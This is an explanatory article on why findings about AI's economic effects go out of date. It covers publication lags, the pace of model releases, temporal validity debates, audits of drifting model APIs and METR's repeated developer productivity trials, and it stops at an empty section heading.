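# Measuring the Economic Effects of AI While AI Keeps Changing

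## Why do findings about AI and the economy go out of date?

Economists study the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) much as they studied those of earlier machines, by looking at who uses it, how much those people produce, and what happens to jobs, wages and prices. Most recent studies concern generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images on request, and especially the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A careful study takes years, but companies replace these systems within months. A government may therefore rely on a published result about a tool that hardly anyone still uses.

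### Some basic terms

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. If a call-centre agent resolves 2 customer problems an hour in January and 2.3 in June, her labour productivity has risen by 15%. For a whole country, statisticians divide the inflation-adjusted value of everything produced by the total hours worked.

The treatment effect of AI is the difference that having it causes in an outcome. This is hard to measure because workers who take up a new tool early may be keener or better trained than their colleagues, and would have done well anyway. If Y(1) is a worker's output with the tool and Y(0) is her output without it, the treatment effect for her is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both at the same moment. A randomized trial gets around this problem by assigning the tool at random, and the people who don't get it form the control group. If both groups are large, they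 should differ on average only in whether they have the tool, so the difference between their average outputs estimates the average treatment effect.

A trial tests one model vintage, meaning a particular version of an AI system with the tools attached to it, although the notation treats AI as one thing that a worker either has or lacks. A trial of a 2020 system estimates what that system adds to unaided work. An official in 2026 wants to know what a 2026 system adds, often compared with a 2024 system that people already had.

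Economists also use "vintage" for an official statistic as it stood on a given publication date. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of a quarter's output, for example, and revise it as fuller records arrive, so one quarter has several data vintages.

A capability level is how much a given AI system can do, measured on a stated scale such as a combined score on many tests. It does not depend on the date. A small, cheap model may reach the same level as the previous year's best model, and an office that never updates its software stays at the same level as time passes.

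### From deployment to citation: the call-centre study

The study lag is the time between when a study uses an AI system and when its result is published. First, a firm deploys a tool, and researchers collect data for long enough to see an effect. They then analyse the data and circulate a working paper, a public draft that no journal has yet reviewed. A journal sends the paper to referees, the authors revise it, and the journal eventually publishes it. Policymakers and their advisers then cite the published version, often for years.

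*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), one of the most cited studies of generative AI in a workplace, went through all of these stages. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested responses during chats, which agents could use or ignore. The study was not a randomized trial. The company gave the assistant to some agents earlier than others, and the study compared agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the assistant.

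Access to the assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, cutting the time per issue by about 13%. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced agents got slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The tool ran on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. According to an online summary of the study, *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), the data run from autumn 2020 to probably early 2022. Set beside OpenAI's releases, the study's history looks like this:

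| Stage | Date | OpenAI's newest major model |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment begins | Autumn 2020 | GPT-3 |
| Data end | Probably early 2022 | GPT-3, with updates |
| First working paper | 23 April 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Revised working paper | 6 November 2024 | o1, in a preview version |
| Journal publication | Second issue of 2025 | o3 |

That is three to six generations after GPT-3, depending on how strictly they are counted. The broad count includes GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3. The strict count includes only GPT-3.5 (which powered the first ChatGPT), GPT-4, and the reasoning models that began with o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the first working paper appeared, so by either count the finding was already two generations old when outsiders could first read it.

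The journal accounts for only about two years of this lag. About two and a half years had already passed before the working paper existed. The average effect changed little during review, so a reader who wanted only that figure would have lost little by using the working paper. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the working paper in 2023, summarised the gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found as nearly 14%, and the figure in the 2025 journal version is 15%.

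Citation lengthens the lag further. *Position* (Lee, 2026), a machine-learning conference paper that reviews what economists know about AI and work, reports that field evidence in customer support "finds" gains concentrated among less experienced workers. The present tense is customary in academic writing, but it makes it easy for a reader in 2026 to mistake a finding about a GPT-3 assistant for one about the assistants now on sale.

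A more recent study has a similar gap. In 2023, Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, used its own Qwen language models to develop an assistant for the agents who handle after-sales complaints on its Taobao marketplace. *Generative AI in Action*, the field experiment on that assistant, dates from March 2026, about three years later.

### How slowly economics publishes

The journal stage is the one part of the study lag for which good figures exist. Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022), in *Publishing Economics*, collected submission, acceptance and publication dates from leading journals in several fields. Their economics sample covers four of the discipline's five most prestigious journals, together with the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. For articles published in 2020, the delays in months were:

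| Journals | Mean, submission to acceptance | Mean, submission to publication | Slowest tenth, submission to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (5 journals) | 26 | 34 | 59 or more |
| Political science and psychology (3 journals) | 14 | 23 | 32 or more |
| *Nature* and *PNAS* | 7 | 9 | 15 or more |

The economics figures had hardly changed since 2012–13, when acceptance took 25 months on average, even though authors could by then submit everything online. For three of the economics journals, Hadavand and colleagues also measured how long authors and journals each held a paper. Half of the papers published there went through three rounds of submission. In the middle of the distribution, authors and journals each held the paper for about 10 months. Among the slowest papers, authors held them for 26 months and journals for 18, so much of the worst delay comes from researchers who are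 slow to revise. Hadavand and colleagues' own article was forthcoming in June 2022, but the published version didn't come out until 2024.

Journals now often post an article online within weeks of accepting it, so the 26-month figure is a better guide than the 34-month one to when a reader can see the final text. Both figures start at submission, however, so they leave out the time spent on deployment, data collection and analysis, which took up more than half of the lag in the call-centre case.

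Economists rely heavily on working papers, the obvious remedy for publication delays. Hadavand and colleagues doubt that they help much, because nobody has refereed them and there are so many that readers struggle to keep up. That seems right for a settled subject, but the case for working papers is stronger for AI. Although two years of refereeing may improve an estimate, the tool it describes will be two years older by the end.

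### How fast the models change

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, o3 in April, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1 in November. That is roughly one major release every three months. At this rate, OpenAI would make eight or nine major releases during the average wait between an economics paper's submission and acceptance.

Measures of capability are more informative than counts of releases, since a company can put a new version number on a small improvement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted several candidate curves to the history of four capability measures and checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up in three of the four, and the speed-up seemed to come from reasoning models.

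The most detailed outside look at a single developer is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

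This conclusion is based on scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI devised. Bot Mutiny reports that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), so one year now brings roughly as much progress as two years did before.

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations for the drop: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than those of its rivals. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI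 developers". Outsiders can partly check the index result, but they cannot check most of what persuaded METR. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

Even by the cautious estimates, AI now progresses more during a publication delay than it used to. An economics article takes an average of 34 months from submission to publication. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, AI would make as much progress on the index in that time as it used to make in about 65 months. At 1.4 times, it would make about 48 months' worth. These figures assume that the new pace lasts, but nobody knows whether it will, and it could also rise. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating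 AI research right now*, argues that such help could compound as better models speed up the work on their successors. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

None of this shows that the economic effects of AI are growing at the same rate. A given rise in an index of test scores doesn't correspond to a fixed rise in the number of issues a support agent resolves per hour. A model could make twice as much progress on mathematics problems without making the agent any more productive at helping customers who have lost their passwords.

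### Björkegren's argument

The economist Daniel Björkegren argued in *Nature* in 2026 that estimates of cause and effect can be outdated by the time they are published, and that controlled studies miss AI's wider effects. These are separate criticisms, and a remedy for one may not address the other.

A GPT-3 assistant raised output at the call-centre company by about 15%, and newer models do not make that result false. They do make it less safe to assume that the result applies today. How safe the assumption is depends on the finding's temporal validity, the degree to which a finding from one period holds in a later one. The old estimate could be too low or too high for current models. A stronger assistant might help agents more, or it might answer most customers by itself and leave agents with only the hardest cases. In the second case, issues resolved per agent-hour could fall while the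 company's costs also fell.

Even if researchers could publish overnight, controlled comparisons would still miss AI's wider economic effects. They measure the gap between people with the tool and people without it, so they cannot detect an effect that reaches both groups equally. If every customer support company adopts an AI assistant, the price of support may fall, clients may buy more of it, and companies may hire more agents or dismiss some. Comparing two groups of agents inside one company would not reveal these changes. Lee similarly argues that the workplace experiments give credible local estimates but limited guidance on how AI spreads and how it affects the labour market as a whole.

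Controlled studies can also overstate AI's benefits. The essay *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* notes that researchers tend to pick narrow, well-defined tasks, prompt participants to use AI, and often train them. Ordinary workers have to learn how to use it and decide for themselves when to do so. This may be one reason gains in small studies do not show up in national figures.

Economists still have reason to run experiments rather than just observe the economy. Firms adopt AI where they expect it to be profitable, and a labour shortage can push a firm towards AI, so a simple correlation between adoption and productivity may be weak evidence that one causes the other. Broad economic data do not arrive quickly either. Björkegren's points are better read as limits on what a single estimate can support than as a case against experiments.

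### Three different delays

Much confusion about whether a finding is "out of date" comes from failing to distinguish delays in capability, adoption and measurement. Lee treats the underlying obstacles separately, and it helps to separate the delays too.

The delay in capability is the gap between the models a study examined and the models available when someone reads it. The call-centre study already had such a gap when it was first released, and faster model development widens the gap.

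The delay in adoption is the gap between what AI can do and what firms do with it. This delay was very long in earlier technological changes. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in an IMF (2025) article, found that steam power brought its productivity gains in Britain only after 1830, decades after James Watt's engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to matter much, and the full benefits required broad reorganisation. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, gave the example of the tractor, which farmers in the Wheat Belt took up in the 1920s but which took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. AI is spreading quickly by comparison, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most US firms were using it lightly or not at all. Their Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and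 the U.S. Economy*, is based mostly on analysis from June 2026.

Slow adoption can keep an old study useful, because the AI people use at work may lag well behind the best available. If many companies still run a simple assistant that suggests replies, a trial of such an assistant describes them better than a trial of the newest model would. But a supplier can also replace the model behind an online service overnight, so the AI a company uses can become much more capable while its way of working stays the same.

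Measurement delay is the time between a change in the economy and its appearance in the statistics. Lee notes that government surveys suffer from falling response rates, record few details about tasks, and appear with a substantial lag. The statistical categories are also part of the problem. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) examines how poorly current statistical frameworks suit generative AI. When someone saves an hour by using a free chatbot, statisticians have no market transaction to record, as they would for a paid subscription. First official figures may also be revised.

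Carollo and colleagues judged AI's effects on US employment and productivity to be small so far, but a small effect in the national data is hard to interpret. The models may do less for ordinary work than their test scores suggest, most firms may not yet be making serious use of them, or some of the change may already have happened without showing up in the statistics yet. A new trial with a current model would help test the first explanation but would do almost nothing to distinguish between the other two.

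## What part of a finding expires when the technology changes?

The call-centre study's main claims are that the assistant raised output, that the gain was about 15%, and that less experienced agents gained most. Each claim can go out of date without the others. A stronger model might double the average gain and still help novices most, or it might leave the average unchanged and shift the gain to experienced agents. The political scientist Kevin Munger has argued that past data cannot settle which claims will still hold, though his critics reply that understanding the causes often can.

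### The support condition

Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, treats temporal validity as a form of external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the study that produced it. External validity is usually about other places or groups of people, but Munger applies it to the future. Since a study must end before anyone can use its findings, every use applies them to a later time than the one studied.

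He takes his formal setup from the economists Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer, who in 2005 tried to predict how well a job-training programme would work in one location from its results in another. The setup works equally well with two periods. Let D = 0 for a worker in the period that researchers studied and D = 1 for a worker in the later period that an official cares about. Let X stand for the circumstances that affect the outcome, such as the worker's experience. The support condition requires that, for some small positive number δ and every value x that X can take,

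δ < Pr(D = 1 | X = x) < 1 − δ.

Forecasting needs only the right-hand half of the condition. Every circumstance that matters in the target period must already occur in the studied one. If a circumstance occurs only in the target period, the probability that a worker in that circumstance comes from that period is 1, and the condition fails.

Carrying a result forward also requires that workers in the same circumstances respond alike, on average, in both periods, and that the treatment be the same in both. When all three assumptions hold, the calculation is simple. Suppose an assistant helped new agents resolve 0.6 more issues an hour and did nothing for experienced ones. If half of the agents in the study were new, the average gain was 0.3 issues an hour. If only a fifth of agents are new today, the gain today is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. This calculation is possible because the old study included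 both new and experienced agents.

Reweighting old data does not work when a technology introduces a new capability. Munger gives the example of governments that could once secure favourable news coverage through censorship. This became much harder when enough people had camera phones and internet access, as the Arab Spring uprisings of the early 2010s showed. In studies from before the mid-2000s, the variable "has a smartphone" was zero for everyone, so no reweighting of that data could show what censorship does in a country where smartphones are common.

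With AI, the treatment itself often changes. Suppose a support assistant can now look up an order and issue the refund. No agent in the GPT-3 study had such a tool, but a dataset that records only whether an agent had the assistant would put both tools in the same column. The comparison group changes too. An agent without the company's assistant in 2026 may have ChatGPT on her phone, which no agent had in 2020. Both parts of the treatment effect Y(1) − Y(0) have changed, and we can't tell from the old estimate by how much.

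Munger expects such breaks to be normal, because the set of relevant circumstances keeps growing. He writes r for the pace of this growth, but the notation in his draft is loose. He defines r as a length of time and then says that faster technological progress increases it. *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* gives an example from his own field, a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram that researchers ran in 2020 and published in 2023. One of them replaced users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Munger calls the study "already historical" because Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed between those years, under pressure from TikTok.

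### Can knowledge of causes fill the gap?

Munger made the argument more precise in a 2023 article in *Research & Politics*, *Temporal Validity as Meta-Science*. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* (Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument's central contradiction. Applying a finding elsewhere requires knowledge of the target setting, but for any prediction that setting is in the future, which nobody has knowledge of. Munger concludes that where knowledge decays fast enough, rigorous causal research isn't worth the resources it takes.

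Jang and colleagues accept that this would be troubling if the only purpose of research were to produce numbers guaranteed to hold in the future. But they point out that even a randomized trial depends on assumptions about how the world works, such as that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome and that the treatment has no hidden versions. Since assumptions are unavoidable, the researcher's job is to find reasonable ones, which come from knowledge of mechanisms. People don't need data from tomorrow to be confident that a light switch will turn off the lamp then, because they understand that the mechanism stays the same in normal use.

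Jang and colleagues also argue that much of the drift in effects comes from people adapting to incentives, which researchers can study. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about forecasting in 1976. Their example is published death rates for surgery, which appear to have led hospitals to favour healthier patients and left sicker ones worse off. The size of that response might be hard to forecast, but its direction is easy to understand given what the hospitals were rewarded for.

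The light switch is an easier case, however, because its wiring is simple and well understood. Nobody understands how a support agent's habits respond to a better AI assistant nearly as well. Lucas's argument also depends on a demanding condition, as Jang and colleagues admit: outsiders can predict people's responses only if both groups expect the same kinds of shocks.

The two sides partly agree. Munger writes that theory is the only recourse in a truly new setting, and that researchers can't avoid appealing to some "similarity" between old and new. Jang and colleagues grant that some changes are unforeseeable. They differ mainly over where effort should go. Munger wants more plain description, which researchers can update easily. Jang and colleagues think short-lived effects are worth measuring before they vanish, since they may reveal a mechanism that lasts longer. Their case therefore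 depends on how well a mechanism learned from an old version applies to a new one.

### The same models, a year later

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of bias in AI models, offers a test. Facchini asked language models to act as a venture capital investor. Each model read a startup pitch and a short founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in university and in name, which signalled gender and origin. Half had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half a less prestigious university in the same country. Each run consisted of 5,400 separate requests. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, for a total of 248,400 requests.

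Of the four models in the first audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available by the same route under the same name a year later. Its name included a release date, which is supposed to fix the version, and the saved prompt files from the two years were identical. The table gives some of the gaps in the amount invested, in standard deviations, so a gap of 0.47 is about half the typical spread.

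| Gap in GPT-4.1's investments | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over non-elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female over male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese over US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British over US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The nine gaps Facchini tested had together changed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). No single gap passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names as the units, so the evidence supports a change in the overall pattern, not in any particular gap. The October repeat adds support, because the elite gap had shrunk by a fifth over the year but then barely moved in five weeks.

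The cause is unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model or served a different model under the same name. Facchini's software did not log which model answered in 2025, so the claim that it was GPT-4.1 depends on the code that made the requests.

Facchini also tested the newer models that providers offered in place of the old ones. Founders from elite universities received more money in all sixteen runs, across five providers, but the size and form of the advantage varied widely. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among those it funded, gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

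Facchini proposes that language models favour elite founders because the models learn from similar texts, which reflect investors' past preference for prestigious degrees. This explanation correctly implies that the next model will favour elite founders too, but it gives no usable forecast of how much, or of whether the preference will appear in the decision or the amount. Jang and colleagues are therefore right about the direction of the effect, and Munger's pessimism about its size is justified. The success on direction is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because Facchini framed the hypothesis after collecting the first two rounds of data. In the last round, with the direction fixed in advance, elite founders had an advantage in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, but that round varied the pitch and so provides less evidence about change over time.

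This is also an easier case than workplace productivity, because the bias is only in the model's answers, while a support agent's output depends on what she does with them.

Facchini's result suggests that choosing a fixed version, the usual precaution, may not keep the model from changing. No provider's contract in the study guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral said they would give six months' notice before retiring a model, but gave three months in the cases Facchini could check. From 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in a changelog.

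Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for such changes more widely in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They monitored 189 online model services hourly for over four months, sending each one the letter "x" and recording the probabilities it gave to possible next words or word fragments. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that something in the service has changed. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, and 34 of the changes involved open-weight models, which other companies can download and host. The method can detect a single step of extra training, so many of these changes may be too small for a user to notice. Still, researchers running a six-month trial can't assume that a tool with the same name has stayed the same.

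### Parts of a tool that change at different speeds

If the size of an effect is more likely to change than its direction, it would help to know which features of a tool each depends on. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, suggest a way to separate these features. They randomly assigned pupils to four weeks of either Medly, an AI tutoring platform for school science in England, or revision by any other means. After adjustment for earlier scores, the Medly group scored 13.95 out of 35 on the final test, and the other group scored 11.39.

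That result is provisional. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 285 never took the second, and dropout was higher in the control group. Medly also paid for the evaluation. But Harrison and colleagues draw a distinction that doesn't depend on the score. They separate a tool's technology (the model and interface) from its functions, such as giving feedback or adjusting difficulty, and from its purpose, such as helping pupils find and correct their errors. They expect the technology to change quickly, the functions more slowly, and the purpose most slowly.

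The same division can be applied to the call-centre assistant:

| Part of the tool | In the call centre | Claim that depends on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | GPT-3 and the interface around it | The gain was about 15% |
| Function | Suggests replies that an agent may use or ignore | Less experienced agents gained most |
| Purpose | Resolve customers' problems | Issues resolved per hour is a useful measure |

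The 15% estimate expires first, because a better model could change it overnight. The advantage for novices should last longer if it arose because the assistant gave them answers they hadn't yet learned. But if the assistant starts handling routine customers itself, that advantage could disappear, because novices may lose the easy cases on which it helped them. Issues resolved per agent-hour would also stop being a useful measure.

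Programming tools have already changed function in this way. Early versions of GitHub's Copilot suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. The agentic tools of 2026 can take a task, edit many files and run the tests. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, warns that findings from 2023 on early Copilot may not apply to these tools. A 2023 estimate of how much faster people type code with suggestions is a weak guide to the gain from delegating a whole task.

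The order in which the parts expire is a proposal, since Harrison and colleagues tested only one version of Medly. The parts also affect each other. A more accurate model can change a tool's function even if the screen stays the same. For example, agents who once read each suggested reply may start sending them unread. A study of the older version would then be misleading about the newer one.

### What a study should record

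Later readers can make these judgements only if they know what a study tested. Three of the threats listed in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) are relevant here. Results from one model version may not apply to the next. A provider may update the model during a trial, so that participants receive different treatments under one label. The original model may also become unavailable, so that nobody can reproduce the study. The guidelines offer a sentence template that ties each claim to its population, type of AI access, comparison, outcome and period. In roughly that form, the call-centre finding would read: among 5,172 support agents at one company, access to a GPT-3 assistant increased the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, compared with agents who did not yet have it, between autumn 2020 and probably early 2022.

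Few studies supply that much detail. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study came out. Only 7 of the 40 identified the exact model version, and only 3 clearly reran any of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these figures don't estimate how common the problem is across the field. A recent study can still rely on old models. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 had newest models that were between 455 and 722 days old.

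Iacono proposes a standard set of "Model Facts" for every paper, and *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) makes the model name, version and study date compulsory. Combined with the problems described above, these proposals suggest that a study should record:

- The exact model and version, with its dated identifier, the company that served it, and the version name returned with each answer. "ChatGPT" or "Copilot" alone covers many different systems.
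- The tools and settings around the model, such as web search, access to company records and the amount of reasoning allowed, and whether the system could act or only suggest.
- The prompts, word for word, including any standing instructions that users did not see. Facchini could rule out a change of wording only because the old files survived.
- The training that participants received and their earlier experience with AI. Of the six teachers who answered Harrison and colleagues' survey, four had attended a session run by Medly and two had not.
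- What the comparison group used, including chatbots that people brought in themselves.
- The dates on which data collection began and ended, along with any known updates in between. A publication date can't stand in for these.
- The price, who paid it, and any limits on use. A time saving that did not cover the cost of the tool in the study may do so after a price cut, even if the tool works exactly as before.

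## What happens when an experiment is repeated with newer AI?

The most direct way to check whether an old result still holds is to repeat the experiment with current tools. METR has come closest to this. In 2025 it started two trials of AI coding tools among experienced software developers, six months apart and with nearly the same design. AI slowed the developers down in the first trial and seemed to speed them up a little in the second, but METR decided it couldn't trust the second figure, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

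### The first trial, early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and help to improve. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The control group was therefore a set of tasks, and the same person worked both with and without AI.

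The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so a value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by even more, 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for that.

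The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts who made forecasts were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%.

Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible causes and found some evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and it was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote. This analysis is speculative, since 16 people are too few to test so many explanations. But of the five causes, reliability is the one a new model is most likely to change, and Becker and colleagues expected that a more reliable AI could speed up the same developers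 on the same projects.

A different result in a second trial would not by itself show that the tools had improved. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the first trial, assumes that AI's effect varies from trial to trial as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeated trials could give results from −55% to +193% even with no progress in AI. Under the same model, the probability of a slowdown is 66% to 79%, so a slowdown is much less certain than most accounts of the trial suggest.

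### The repeat, late 2025

METR began the second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
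|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, everyone | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the late-2025 results rules out zero effect, but the change between the trials is somewhat clearer. For the returning developers, a task with AI took 0.82 times as long as one without it, compared with 1.19 times for all 16 developers in the first trial. The ratio of those two numbers is 0.69, and the published intervals imply a range of roughly 0.5 to 0.95 if we assume for simplicity that the estimates are independent. That looks like an improvement, but only ten of the 16 developers came back, so the two figures don't cover the same group.

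The tools and the developers had changed along with the models. During 2025 developers took up agentic tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which differed from the earlier tools in function as well as quality. The returning developers also had months of extra practice.

The new developers had a smaller estimated gain than the returning developers. This is unexpected because their projects included smaller and younger ones, where the first trial gave reason to expect AI to help more. The intervals are wide, so the difference may be due to chance. It may also come from who took part and which tasks they submitted, which is where METR found the main problems.

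### How the control group was lost

The design needs developers who will do about half of their tasks without AI. By late 2025 a growing share refused, and METR concluded that the trial was missing the people who expected the most from AI. METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main reason and that its pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 contributed. Expectations and pay both changed between the trials, so the data can't show how much each mattered.

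Developers who did join could still keep tasks out of the trial. In surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they had withheld some because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has eight small fixes to make and two large features to write. AI saves no time on the fixes but a lot on the features.

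| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small fixes | 16 | 16 | 0% |
| Two large features | 20 | 6 | −70% |
| All ten tasks | 36 | 22 | −39% |

If she submits only the fixes, the trial will show that AI saves her no time, although it would cut her total hours by 39%. Randomization can't correct this, because the coin flip only divides the tasks she submitted. METR's own estimates come from a regression on the logarithm of time, which gives a two-hour task as much weight as a ten-hour one. That method would show a 21% saving on the full list but still none on the submitted tasks.

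After the coin flip, some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI falls and AI looks less useful than it is. This is a more basic flaw than withholding tasks, because it biases the comparison even among the tasks that developers submitted.

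Working time became harder to measure. A developer who gives a job to an AI agent may work on something unrelated until the agent finishes, or run several agents at once. If the agent takes three hours and she spends twenty minutes instructing it and checking its work, she could log either figure. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slow, while counting only the twenty minutes leaves out any attention she loses by switching between jobs. Some developers also said that the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the recorded times weren't always for equivalent work.

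METR thinks its late-2025 estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. It also believes, from conversations with participants, that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", but the intervals in the table don't establish that.

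In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside analyst TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks might affect the result. Across all developers, TFD found a speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD calculated that the overall speed-up would be about 20% if half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those at the high end of the data.

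TFD describes this as a rough exercise that deliberately errs on the high side, but the result could still be too low. If developers withheld nearly all the 20-hour jobs, the support condition from the previous section fails within a single trial, and the submitted tasks can't show how AI affects such jobs.

Better pay might bring some developers back, but the cost rises as AI improves, and the AI-free half of the trial becomes most expensive for the jobs that AI speeds up most. At $50 an hour, a job that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it costs $100 in the half that allows AI and $1,000 in the half that doesn't.

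### Speed and value

Even a trial with perfect timekeeping would measure only how much faster people finish assigned tasks. An employer or a government usually wants to know how much more valuable people's work has become. The gains in speed and value can differ because people change what they do when some tasks take less time.

In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, she writes four documents and four pull requests (pieces of code submitted for review), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. She still divides her day equally between the two, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests. There are three ways to calculate her gain:

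- Her old tasks used to take 8 hours and would now take 6, so on those she is 33% more productive.
- Her new tasks take 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, which makes the gain 50%.
- The gain in value depends on how well extra pull requests make up for a lack of extra documents. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

The gain in value lies between the other two as long as people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. With a bigger change in speed, the three figures differ widely. If a pull request once took five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new tasks and 124% in value. METR warns that the order can reverse when people misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in the first trial did.

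METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people take on only because AI has made them quick. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't help with the rest of her work, this week's tasks would have taken her 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks without it, so she completed them 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters to her research, AI has barely changed the value of her work.

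### What workers report about themselves

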